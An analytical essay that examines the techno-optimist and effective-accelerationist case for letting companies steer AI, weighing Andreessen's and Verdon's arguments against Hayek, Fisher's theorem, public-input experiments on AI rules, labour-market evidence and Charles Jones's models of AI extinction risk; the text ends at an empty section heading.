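# The techno-optimist and accelerationist case for letting builders steer AI

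## Who makes the case and what they propose

Techno-optimism is Marc Andreessen's name for the view that technology and free markets together are the main source of human progress. Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, set it out in two 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* in June and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its members want technology and markets, and above all AI, to develop faster. The two camps differ over philosophy but agree that companies competing in open markets should set the pace and direction of AI.

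Andreessen and the accelerationists want builders to steer AI, which means deciding how fast it develops, what it is for and what rules govern it. Builders are the founders, engineers, companies and investors who make and fund AI systems. The alternative is steering by publics, meaning citizens acting together through elections, legislatures, the regulators they authorise, or organised deliberation. Andreessen and the accelerationists seldom attack voters, but they do attack planners, regulators and credentialed experts.

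Andreessen co-created the Mosaic web browser, the basis of Netscape, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. The firm has invested heavily in AI. TIME reported that it backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. In January 2026 it raised more than $15 billion, its largest fundraising, including $1.7 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion across five funds for tech startup investments* (2026). The same year, SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor and Stripe agreed to buy the model marketplace OpenRouter. The firm had invested in both, and The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* put their combined worth to the firm at over $8 billion.

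At the start of Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the newsletter's writer, Ben Thompson, raised the worry that investors find it hard not to "talk their book", or promote what they own. That is a reason to check their arguments before accepting them, but it doesn't justify rejecting them. Andreessen applies the same rule to his opponents, at least in principle. He writes that people who earn salaries or grants by spreading alarm about AI probably have selfish motives, but that their arguments still deserve an answer on their merits.

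### The two essays

Andreessen wrote the June essay because he thought fear of AI had begun to shape law. He told Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and that he could not leave the demands for regulation unanswered, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. The European Union had already proposed its AI Act, and in May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had urged a US Senate subcommittee to regulate the technology.

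The essay opens by defining AI as a computer program that people own and control. Andreessen then argues that human intelligence improves almost every outcome in life, from health to income to creative work. Because AI will add to human intelligence, he reasons, it can improve almost everything people care about. Every child could have an endlessly patient tutor, and every scientist and political leader could have an assistant. He explains the fear of AI as a moral panic, which he says important new technologies have always set off. He grants that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic may start from a legitimate concern, but he thinks the panic makes the concern harder to deal with.

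He goes through five fears and rejects four of them:

- AI will not decide to kill humanity, because it is not alive and has no goals of its own, any more than a toaster does.
- Worry about "harmful" AI output is mostly a demand for control over speech. Andreessen bases this on fights over social media, where, he says, each restriction led to calls for more.
- AI will not cause mass unemployment. Higher productivity lowers prices, which leaves buyers with money for other things, and the new demand creates new jobs.
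- AI will not concentrate wealth, because its owners earn most by selling to everybody. Tesla, his example, started with an expensive sports car in order to pay for cheaper models.

He accepts the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He adds that the greatest danger is that China rather than the West will come to dominate AI.

The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, complains of a bait-and-switch in which Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he lists its benefits but as only code when he turns to its dangers. The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, because a tutor can behave patiently without wanting anything. But a system could also behave dangerously without wanting anything, which weakens Andreessen's reply to the first fear, since that reply depends on AI having no wants.

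The October manifesto, by contrast, is a creed of about 5,200 words, with about 108 statements in 15 parts, according to Wikipedia's article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The article lists scrutiny of the technology industry after the scandal around cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried as one influence on Andreessen's thinking. Andreessen's own stated grievance is much older and broader than AI policy. He writes that society has undergone a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology for six decades, under names such as sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle (the rule that possible serious harm justifies restraint even before the harm is proven).

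Andreessen's positive argument starts from growth. He writes that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so technology is the only source that can last. He argues that markets are the best way to organise it, partly because of Friedrich Hayek's point that no central body can gather the knowledge scattered through an economy. New technology lowers prices, which frees up spending that rewards further invention. Andreessen calls this loop the techno-capital machine and defines accelerationism as the deliberate effort to keep it going. Its two main inputs are intelligence and energy, which is why he gives AI and nuclear power their own parts of the manifesto.

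The manifesto contains almost no policy. For that one has to go back to June.

### The plan

Andreessen closes the June essay with five proposals:

1. Large AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can. They should not be free to achieve regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it ought to restrain, or to form a cartel under government protection.
2. Startups should build just as fast. Governments should neither shield the big companies from them nor give them assistance.
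3. Open-source AI, which anyone may use and modify, should spread freely and face no regulatory barriers at all.
4. Governments and private firms should together use AI to strengthen society's defences, against the misuse of AI and also against problems such as disease, malnutrition and climate change.
5. The private sector, the scientific establishment and governments should act in concert to drive American and Western AI to global dominance, "including ultimately inside China itself".

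This gives the state a large role. Two of the five proposals assign it work, and the last calls for its full power. Earlier in the essay, Andreessen also relies on criminal law. He points out that hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, and says the authorities should prevent them where they can and prosecute them where they cannot. If somebody identifies a new bad use, he writes, "we ban that use".

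The plan includes no prior restraint, meaning any rule that requires a developer to get permission or pass a test before building or releasing a system. The state acts against people who misuse AI, or it works with the companies as a partner. In its summary of a podcast on the essay, Andreessen and Casado's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a16z promises an explanation of why the future of AI "should be decided by the free market". That overstates the position, because the plan also calls for a joint national campaign to beat China, which is industrial policy.

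In his notes, Jacobs asks who is supposed to build all these defences. He suspects that Andreessen welcomes government when it pays people like him and objects only when it regulates. The second proposal partly addresses this suspicion, since it denies startups government assistance. But a campaign on this scale would have to spend public money on somebody, and Andreessen does not say on whom or who would decide.

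### Effective accelerationism

The movement began in 2022 among pseudonymous writers, mostly on Twitter. Its name plays on effective altruism, some of whose members want to slow or stop the most advanced AI. The best-known accelerationist account, Beff Jezos, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which credits the original post to someone called Swarthy and refers readers to another founder, Bayeslord. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing. Verdon then discussed both identities openly, including on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*).

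Verdon and the others draw on Nick Land, the British philosopher whose writing the notes call the founding text of accelerationism. They take from him the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They argue that companies, states and other groups compete for resources, which flow to whichever are most useful to civilisation as a whole. In their view, no official understands this process well enough to control it from above, so the right course is to let it adapt and to speed it up. They support this view with an argument from thermodynamics and call the end point of the process the "technocapital singularity".

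Andreessen draws on the same sources. He credits the phrase "techno-capital machine" to Land, and lists Land, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among the 56 "patron saints" at the end of the manifesto. But he writes that the machine "serves us", and he wants it to support 50 billion people or more. In the e/acc notes, the beneficiary is instead intelligence in general, with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Some in the movement, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists and expect consciousness to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. Verdon has described the project as building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us" (Reason, *Guillaume Verdon*, 2024).

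If the machine exists to serve people, serious harm to people is evidence against running it faster, and could in principle prove Andreessen wrong. Someone who cares about the growth of intelligence in any form could admit the same harm and still favor going faster. The five-point plan doesn't depend on this second view, so a reader can judge the plan without accepting that view.

By 2026 Verdon was running Extropic, a hardware startup he had founded, and was still the movement's main spokesman. In April he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Buterin's rival proposal, d/acc, is to speed up defensive and decentralising technologies rather than all technology. The episode notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describe e/acc as pushing progress as quickly as possible, and d/acc as taking more care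 to avoid concentrated power and loss of control.

Manifold released a long interview, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, in July. It was recorded for a documentary film and has chapters on the physics framework, which was four years old by then, on the idea of a pause, and on "doomers" and the centralisation of power. The question of who will hold power has become more prominent than it was in the early notes. The title question of the Reason interview, for example, was whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to bear arms. That concern is in tension with a plan for the largest companies to go as fast as they can.

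### What the texts say about democracy

Andreessen does not argue against democracy in either essay. In the manifesto he writes that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace", and that weak ones lose to autocratic rivals. His list of enemies includes authoritarianism, bureaucracy, central planning and "vetocracy", a system in which too many parties can block a decision. He is harshest about credentialed experts, whom he calls "unelected, and unaccountable". This is a democratic complaint, because he faults them for answering to nobody. In the June essay he appeals to the majority, telling supporters of limits on AI output that most people in the world do not want them to win.

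Andreessen does not discuss the hard case, in which an elected legislature wants the rule he opposes. Suppose a parliament votes to license powerful AI models and creates an agency to do it. The public would then have steered AI through the ordinary channels, but his plan would still forbid the result because it allows no barriers to open source, whoever sets them. It is fair to infer that his plan would leave the public little to decide before a system is released, though he does not say they should have no vote.

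The e/acc authors attack "technocratic control" but do not discuss elections. They come closest in a side remark favouring network states, new communities with different systems of government that would compete for members and capital. People would express a preference by moving between them, much as customers switch between companies.

In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) rejected Andreessen's claim that techno-optimism is a material philosophy and not a political one. Meyer is right, because the manifesto names statism and socialism as enemies. Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, goes further and counts Andreessen's enthusiasm for Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist and fascist, among the signs of a "technofascism". Andreessen does list Marinetti as a patron saint, and he paraphrases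 a Futurist manifesto on beauty and struggle. However, the borrowed passage is about conquering the unknown, not about how to govern, and the list of patron saints also includes Bertrand Russell and Adam Smith. Land's inclusion is more awkward because he later wrote against democracy in *The Dark Enlightenment*, but Andreessen does not repeat that argument.

The case for letting builders steer AI rests on three claims. The first is that companies competing for customers will direct AI better than any central body could, because markets draw on more knowledge than planners have. The second is that speed does more good than harm, because each delay holds back cures and wealth and, by Andreessen's reckoning, causes deaths. The third is that regulation ends up serving incumbents, because the largest firms are best placed to shape the rules and to bear the cost of complying with them.

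## Whether markets know better than planners or voters

The claim that markets draw on more knowledge than planners is about 80 years old. The economist Friedrich Hayek made it in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), against the idea that a central board could run an economy well if only it had the data. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Much of the knowledge that people need in order to use resources well lies scattered among them, in small and often contradictory pieces.
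2. Prices and competition gather the pieces, because people can profit by acting on what they know.
3. No central body can gather them, or not in time to be useful.
4. So markets should steer AI.

Hayek's examples of people who use scattered knowledge include a shipper who earns a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent who earns his by knowing about short-lived opportunities. Such knowledge goes stale quickly, and it is lost in statistics, which lump together things whose differences in location or quality may be crucial to a decision.

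Hayek uses the example of tin to show how prices gather such knowledge. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, its price goes up. Users of tin economise, some switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn, though hardly any of these people need to know why the price rose.

Much the same holds for AI products. A hospital, a law firm and a games studio each know what a model would be worth to them and which mistakes they could tolerate, and no ministry knows this for all three. Developers learn what to build by seeing which tools these customers pay for and which they drop.

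Andreessen makes a stronger version of the argument. In the manifesto he calls the market "a discovery machine" and writes that the centre "knows nothing". He adds that the market imposes discipline, because a seller whose buyers stay away must learn or leave, while a central institution can carry on regardless. Hayek was more careful. He granted that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge available, although somebody still has to choose the experts. His concession matters for AI because whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is a scientific question, which the hospital can't answer from daily experience with its software.

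### The argument from physics and evolution

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon reaches a similar conclusion from a very different starting point, dissipative adaptation. This is the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and releasing that energy. Verdon infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into entropy. Living things do this, and do more of it by multiplying, so he treats evolution as a special case of the same process. He sees intelligence as a faster version, because a thinking animal can find new resources within its own lifetime. He describes companies and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many such agents, which leads him to Land's idea of capitalism as a form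 of intelligence.

Verdon then applies a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher to policy. Under this theorem, the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Verdon argues that officials who want to make society easier to control tend to make it more uniform, which slows its improvement. He doubts that they could control it anyway, because they have partial information and use simple models of a chaotic system. Even a state that watched everything would have to simplify what it saw into terms that humans can interpret.

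The physics supports less than Verdon takes from it. The result he cites, associated with Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, compares the probability of a process with the probability of its exact reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy produced and k is a constant. The equation explains why changes that give off a lot of heat are hard to undo. It does not rank possible futures by how civilised they are or by any other measure. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than the forest does. The step from molecules to companies is an analogy, so the policy argument has to rest on selection.

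### Fisher's theorem with numbers

Take two equally common kinds of firm. Each year one kind stays the same size, a growth factor of 1.0, and the other grows by a factor of 1.2. Mean growth is 1.1. Each kind lies 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. If both kinds keep their growth factors, the next year's mean is

1.1 + 0.01/1.1 ≈ 1.109

The mean rises because the faster firms now make up about 55% of the total instead of half. Verdon's point is that without variance the mean would not rise.

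If the process runs for ten years, the faster kind reaches about 86% of the total and mean growth reaches about 1.17, but the variance halves. Selection reduces the variety it depends on, so improvement continues only if new kinds of firm keep arriving. This is a good argument against rules that keep newcomers out. The falling variance also means that competition alone can make an industry more uniform.

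A bigger problem is that the calculation doesn't show why the faster firms grow. Suppose they grow by pushing costs onto other people, so that each dollar of their capital does 30 cents of damage a year to outsiders, for which the firms pay nothing. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Once we count the damage, a fast firm turns a dollar into 90 cents in a year, while a slow firm still has its dollar. The average across all firms starts at 95 cents and falls to 94.5 cents after one year and 91.4 cents after ten, while measured growth keeps rising.

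So selection favours whatever helps firms grow, including harm to others that costs the firms nothing. Verdon assumes that resources "typically" go to organisations with utility to civilisation as a whole, but in the example they do not. An accelerationist could reply that societies compete too, and that a society whose firms ruin it will lose to one whose firms do not. That may be true in the long run, but the winning society would be one that made firms pay for the damage they cause, probably by making a rule.

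### Rules are not plans

Hayek argued against central planning, which he defined as "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan". A law that makes developers liable for damage still leaves them to decide what to build, for whom and at what price. Voters can decide that smelters may not poison a river without knowing the price of tin. All three of Hayek's premises could therefore be true and the conclusion about steering AI would still not follow, because the public can set general rules and leave the rest to the market. A liability rule also improves the information in prices, since the firm has to pay for the harm it causes. Hayek does not discuss such rules in the 1945 paper, so neither side can cite it on this point.

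Verdon counts changes in regulation among the top-down interventions whose effects officials cannot predict. He is partly right. An official who must approve a model before anybody has used it needs to know much more than a court that assesses damage afterwards, and a badly chosen test could burden developers without preventing any harm. But if unpredictability ruled out every rule, it would also rule out property law, contract law and the criminal law on which Andreessen relies. Verdon's argument does support simple rules that legislators can revise, which is a useful conclusion but much weaker than the one he wants to draw.

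### The will of the universe

Verdon writes that effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of the universe". This derives what ought to be from what is. A reader objected to this in a comment under the notes, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should feed younger living things. Even if the doctor is right about the ecology, that is no reason to withhold treatment. It is also unclear why a movement is needed to advance the universe's will.

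The better reply is to state the value openly, without appealing to the universe for support. Verdon comes close to this when he writes "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe", and then says what such a person should do. An argument in that form doesn't have to derive a value from a fact, but it gives no guidance to people who care more about what happens to humans. He also appeals to survival, which nearly everyone values, and argues that a civilisation that stands still will eventually fail. But that prediction is not enough to decide whether to require a safety test next year.

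### Errors one can survive

In a market, people learn what succeeds by letting firms try and fail, and this works as long as the failures are small relative to the whole. Suppose one kind of firm carries a 1% chance each year of a disaster that ends the process for everybody. Until the year of the disaster, its fitness in Fisher's calculation is the same as that of a safe firm with the same growth. The chance of avoiding the disaster for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. People disagree about whether AI carries risks of this kind, but if it does, they won't show up in growth rates beforehand.

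Verdon answers that central control is more fragile. If the people at the top of a hierarchy are corrupt or mistaken, everyone below them goes wrong together, whereas separate firms fail one at a time. I expect most critics would accept this argument about a single agency with sweeping powers over AI. The argument is weaker against a rule that forbids one dangerous kind of experiment and permits all others.

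### Planners inside companies

Hayek's argument also counts against some of the builders. Managers inside a company allocate staff and computing power by instruction, much as a planner would. That hardly matters in an industry of thousands of firms, but a few developers make the most capable AI models, and each chooses the default behaviour for all its users. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes the company's attempt to get public input on its models' defaults, calls a model's defaults "powerful".

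Hayek called monopoly the "halfway house" between central planning and competition, which few people like when they see it. The large AI developers compete, so they are not a monopoly, and Andreessen argues that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. His call for companies and governments to act together against China fits poorly with that argument. His support for open-source AI is much more consistent with it, because people who can modify a model don't have to accept its maker's defaults.

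### Buying, leaving and voting

People influence a market in proportion to what they spend. A company that pays $1 million a year for AI has about as much influence on developers as 4,200 people who each pay $20 a month. But buying has advantages over voting. Buyers can show how much they care, get what they chose without first winning a majority, and change their minds next month. They also have a reason to choose carefully, because they pay for a bad choice. A voter gets one vote every few years on a whole bundle of issues and has little reason to study AI policy, since a single vote almost never decides an election.

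Network states rely on people being able to leave. Verdon favours these competing communities and expects them to settle on several workable models of government. A dissatisfied minority could move to live under different rules without having to persuade anyone. But moving separates people from their jobs and families, and the rich can do it most easily. Communities that compete for capital will also listen most to those who have it, so influence will again be weighted by money. Some harms also cross borders, so hackers in a place with lax rules on AI-assisted hacking can still attack someone who has moved away.

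Some people affected by AI systems do not buy them and cannot leave. If an employer's AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the employer, as the customer, has some reason to want a better system because it has lost a good candidate. But the applicant loses more and has no purchase to withhold. Tenants screened by a landlord's AI system and people who live next to a data centre are in the same position. They can go to court if the law gives them a claim, and they can vote for a law that does. Andreessen's own plan also needs legislation, because he wants society to ban bad uses as they appear.

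Voting also has gaps, since children and foreigners have no vote and a majority can ignore the few people a system harms. But voting is the only one of the three methods that gives the rejected applicant the same weight as the employer.

### Whether publics can give usable direction

Hayek described the economic problem as using resources for people's ends, "whose relative importance only these individuals know". Prices are one way to find out what those ends are. Another is to ask people, which several organisations have tried with AI.

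The best-documented attempt dates from 2023, when the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had members of the public write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Moderation removed duplicates and nonsense, among other things, and left 275 statements.

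The researchers chose statements with support across opinion groups, rather than simply the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just under the effective cut-off of 0.723, while one with 95% and 40% would score only 0.38. The researchers turned the winning statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They trained one model on it and a second in the same way, but with Anthropic's own constitution.

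About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, for instance accessibility to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and scored about the same in language (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). People who compared the models in conversation found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

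This is decent evidence that ordinary people can write rules a developer can use, with no obvious loss of quality. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, and such conflicts are most of what makes politics difficult. The researchers made many choices themselves, too. For example, they removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that the model had no way to do so.

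*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". This description is only partly fair, because multiplying the scores gives a smaller group something close to a veto. But that protects only the groups that the software finds, so a minority spread thinly across both groups would go unnoticed.

In a broader exercise that OpenAI ran in 2025, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of prompts on sensitive subjects. An AI model then ranked the same answers using the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about the limits of speech, such as political and sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle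 or feasibility.

The 80% figure calls for some caution because OpenAI chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and used a judge trained on human preference data. It also never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI made the final decisions throughout, and it was less willing to change its higher-level rules than its lower-level ones.

Both exercises collected individual reactions, with little or no discussion. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab studies what people think after they have learned about a subject and talked it over. In November 2025 it brought together 503 people from the United States and India to consider AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants received vetted briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They were wary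 of agents in medicine and finance but more open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it, which is specific enough for an engineer to build. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. The guiding questions, which appear in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), were how people should use agents and where users see most value in them. Neither covers whether companies should be building agents at this speed.

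California's government has made the largest invitation, which was open to every resident. Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), a questionnaire about jobs, closed in July and was followed by small online discussions. According to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*, a lottery among interested participants filled the places in these discussions, so people with strong views about AI were probably over-represented.

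The results came out in October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The announcement does not give the number of participants, and the themes are so broad that legislators would still have to work out nearly all the details. But the first two themes concern harm to people outside the transaction, which is information that prices leave out.

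All these exercises dealt with how AI should behave or what rules should govern it, and none had the pace of development as its main question. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to take up that question, representative of humanity's diversity and independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would still depend on those companies and governments to carry out its decisions.

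## Whether faster AI does more good than harm

The case for developing AI as fast as possible has five premises: most of the gains from technology go to the people who use it; delay therefore causes deaths; the harms people fear are either moral panics or already crimes; AI is a tool with no goals of its own; and China will win the AI race if the West slows down.

### Who gets the gains

The premise about gains comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated what share of an innovation's value the innovator keeps. Andreessen gives that share as about 2% and concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic".

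Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured 2.2% of the gains from their innovations in American businesses outside farming in the decades after the Second World War. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains how he reached that figure. By his estimate, innovators capture about 7% of the gain in the first year, and their extra profits then shrink by 20% a year as patents expire and rivals copy their innovations. After ten years their share is below 1%. Most of the rest reaches buyers through lower prices.

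The estimate is an average, and the share varies a lot by industry. Weather forecasters keep almost none of the value of their work, while drug makers with strong patents may keep a large fraction. Nordhaus also counts only profits above the normal return on investment, so the owners of an AI company that spends heavily on data centres could earn much more than 2% suggests. Still, users usually gain far more from an invention than its maker does.

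But the estimate leaves out externalities. Suppose a product is worth 2 to its maker and 98 to its users, but does 150 of damage to third parties. The maker profits and the users are happy to buy it, but the world is 50 worse off. If the damage were only 10, a regulator who blocked the product would prevent that damage but lose 100 of value, for a net loss of 90.

The maker's profit is 2 in both cases. So on Nordhaus's figure, profit can be far below a product's social value or far above it, and Andreessen mentions only the first possibility. One possible remedy is a law that makes the maker pay for the damage. The maker could recover 10 by raising its price, and users would still benefit greatly overall. It could not recover 150, because users would stop buying before the price rose that far.

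### Wages

Andreessen thinks most users of AI also gain as workers. He argues that employers pay workers according to what each adds to output, and that technology raises that amount, so an employer must pay more or lose workers to a rival. He says 300 years of history prove this.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson dispute this in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They distinguish average productivity (output divided by the number of workers) from marginal productivity (what one more worker would add). Only marginal productivity gives an employer a reason to hire. If a warehouse installs machines that let 20 people handle the 10,000 boxes a day that 100 people used to pack, output per worker rises fivefold, but a twenty-first worker would add almost nothing.

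Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages rise when technology creates new tasks for people and when workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Their evidence includes early industrial Britain, where real wages stagnated for decades while machines spread. Andreessen could answer that wages eventually rose, but Acemoglu and Johnson attribute much of that rise to unions and wider voting rights, which are ways for the public to steer technology.

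Andreessen also relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. He writes that in a free market it "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". But it doesn't limit how far wages can fall. If an AI system can do a task for $2 an hour, few employers will pay a person much more than that to do it. He expects falling prices to create new demand and new jobs even if AI replaces all existing labour, and to do so again if AI takes the new jobs. He doesn't explain how people would earn money if AI moved into each new industry as soon as it opened.

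American figures for late 2026 don't settle whether faster AI does more good than harm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. In December the International Business Times reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

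Total pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls. If total income grows by 4% while labour's share slips from 50.4% to 49.6%, total pay still rises by about 2.3%. But workers then get less than a proportional part of the growth, which is not what Andreessen leads his readers to expect. These numbers are not a reason to credit or blame AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* urges scepticism about even the most robust findings so far, because companies adopted the current models only recently and lasting effects would probably take years to show up in the data.

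### The charge of murder

Andreessen thinks AI could prevent deaths from many common causes, including car crashes and pandemics. He infers that any slowdown will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

He is right that delay does harm. If a treatment would save 100,000 people a year, then each year of delay means 100,000 people die who could have been saved. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can say who would have lived. Regulators also have an incentive to overlook them, since the public will blame an official for a drug that kills people but rarely for one that comes late.

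"Murder" is still the wrong word, because murder requires intent. Without that requirement, an investor who backed a games studio instead of a cancer laboratory would also be guilty, as would a developer whose rushed model helped someone start an epidemic. Deaths from rushing AI have to be weighed against deaths from delaying it.

Andreessen also generalises too quickly from AI that saves lives to all AI. Requiring a licence for the most capable general models need not delay software that reads medical scans.

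His main historical example is nuclear power. He writes that opponents invented the precautionary principle to stop it, and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic Western mistake of his lifetime. That history is doubtful, because scholars usually trace the principle to West German clean-air policy in the 1970s. The example is stronger, because countries that didn't build reactors often burned coal. Coal has killed far more people for each unit of electricity, so officials who looked only at the dangers of reactors made people less safe.

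This is a strong objection to a rule that would stop a technology because of any possible harm. It is a much weaker objection to milder rules, such as requiring innovators to test a dangerous product before they sell it, which most people accept for medicines. Genetic engineering research, for example, went ahead under strict precautions. Scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on them in 1975 for work with recombinant DNA, and relaxed them as they learned more.

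### How much risk the growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compared the gains and the dangers directly. He imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a fixed yearly risk of killing everybody. Society should keep running it as long as

v(c) ≤ g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts v(c) at about 6 in the United States, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual estimates and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, v(c) rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so continuing is worthwhile until v(c) reaches 10.

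How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should then stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold, at a 33% total risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has a ceiling. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher, at a 4% total risk of extinction.

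If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all. Jones describes his two risk figures as "completely made up", and moving from 1% to 2% cuts the recommended period of explosive growth from 40 years to zero.

In a second model, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting under Jones's assumptions.

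| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Unless γ is close to 1, higher consumption justifies little extinction risk. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. Longer lives justify much more risk, because deaths from cancer and deaths from extinction are measured in the same units. This argument supports Andreessen's position better than anything in his own essays.

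However, Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, while Andreessen needs a comparison between adopting it sooner and later. Jones notes that waiting may be best if safety work can lower the risk in the meantime. His figures allow a rough calculation. If AI halved the death rate from 1% to 0.5% as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean the deaths of an extra 0.5% of the population, or about 40 million people worldwide. Since extinction would kill everyone, a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, counting only people alive today.

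The threshold is lower if we count future generations, who would lose a year of progress from delay but would never exist after extinction. It is also lower if we count years of life instead of lives, since most people who die in a given year are old. Nobody knows how much safer a year of delay would make AI. Andreessen assumes it would make AI no safer, and many of his critics assume it would make AI much safer.

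In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that AI is coming and asked how much society should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones ran 10 million simulations with extinction risks between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. In a third of the simulations, the best level was zero because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

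The 8.1% figure is uncertain because it relies on a guess about how effective the spending is. Jones's remark about incentives does not depend on that figure. He sees "huge externalities" in what AI companies do, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

The timing of AI's gains and dangers may also favour speed less than Andreessen thinks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the large gains come late, because firms must first automate the vast majority of "weak links", the slow steps that hold up everything else. A researcher with a brilliant model, for instance, still has to decide which hypothesis to test. The dangers may come early, because an attacker has to break only one link, for example by hacking a virology lab. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also predicts that weak links will restrain growth, although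 it finds that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'.

### Panics and crimes

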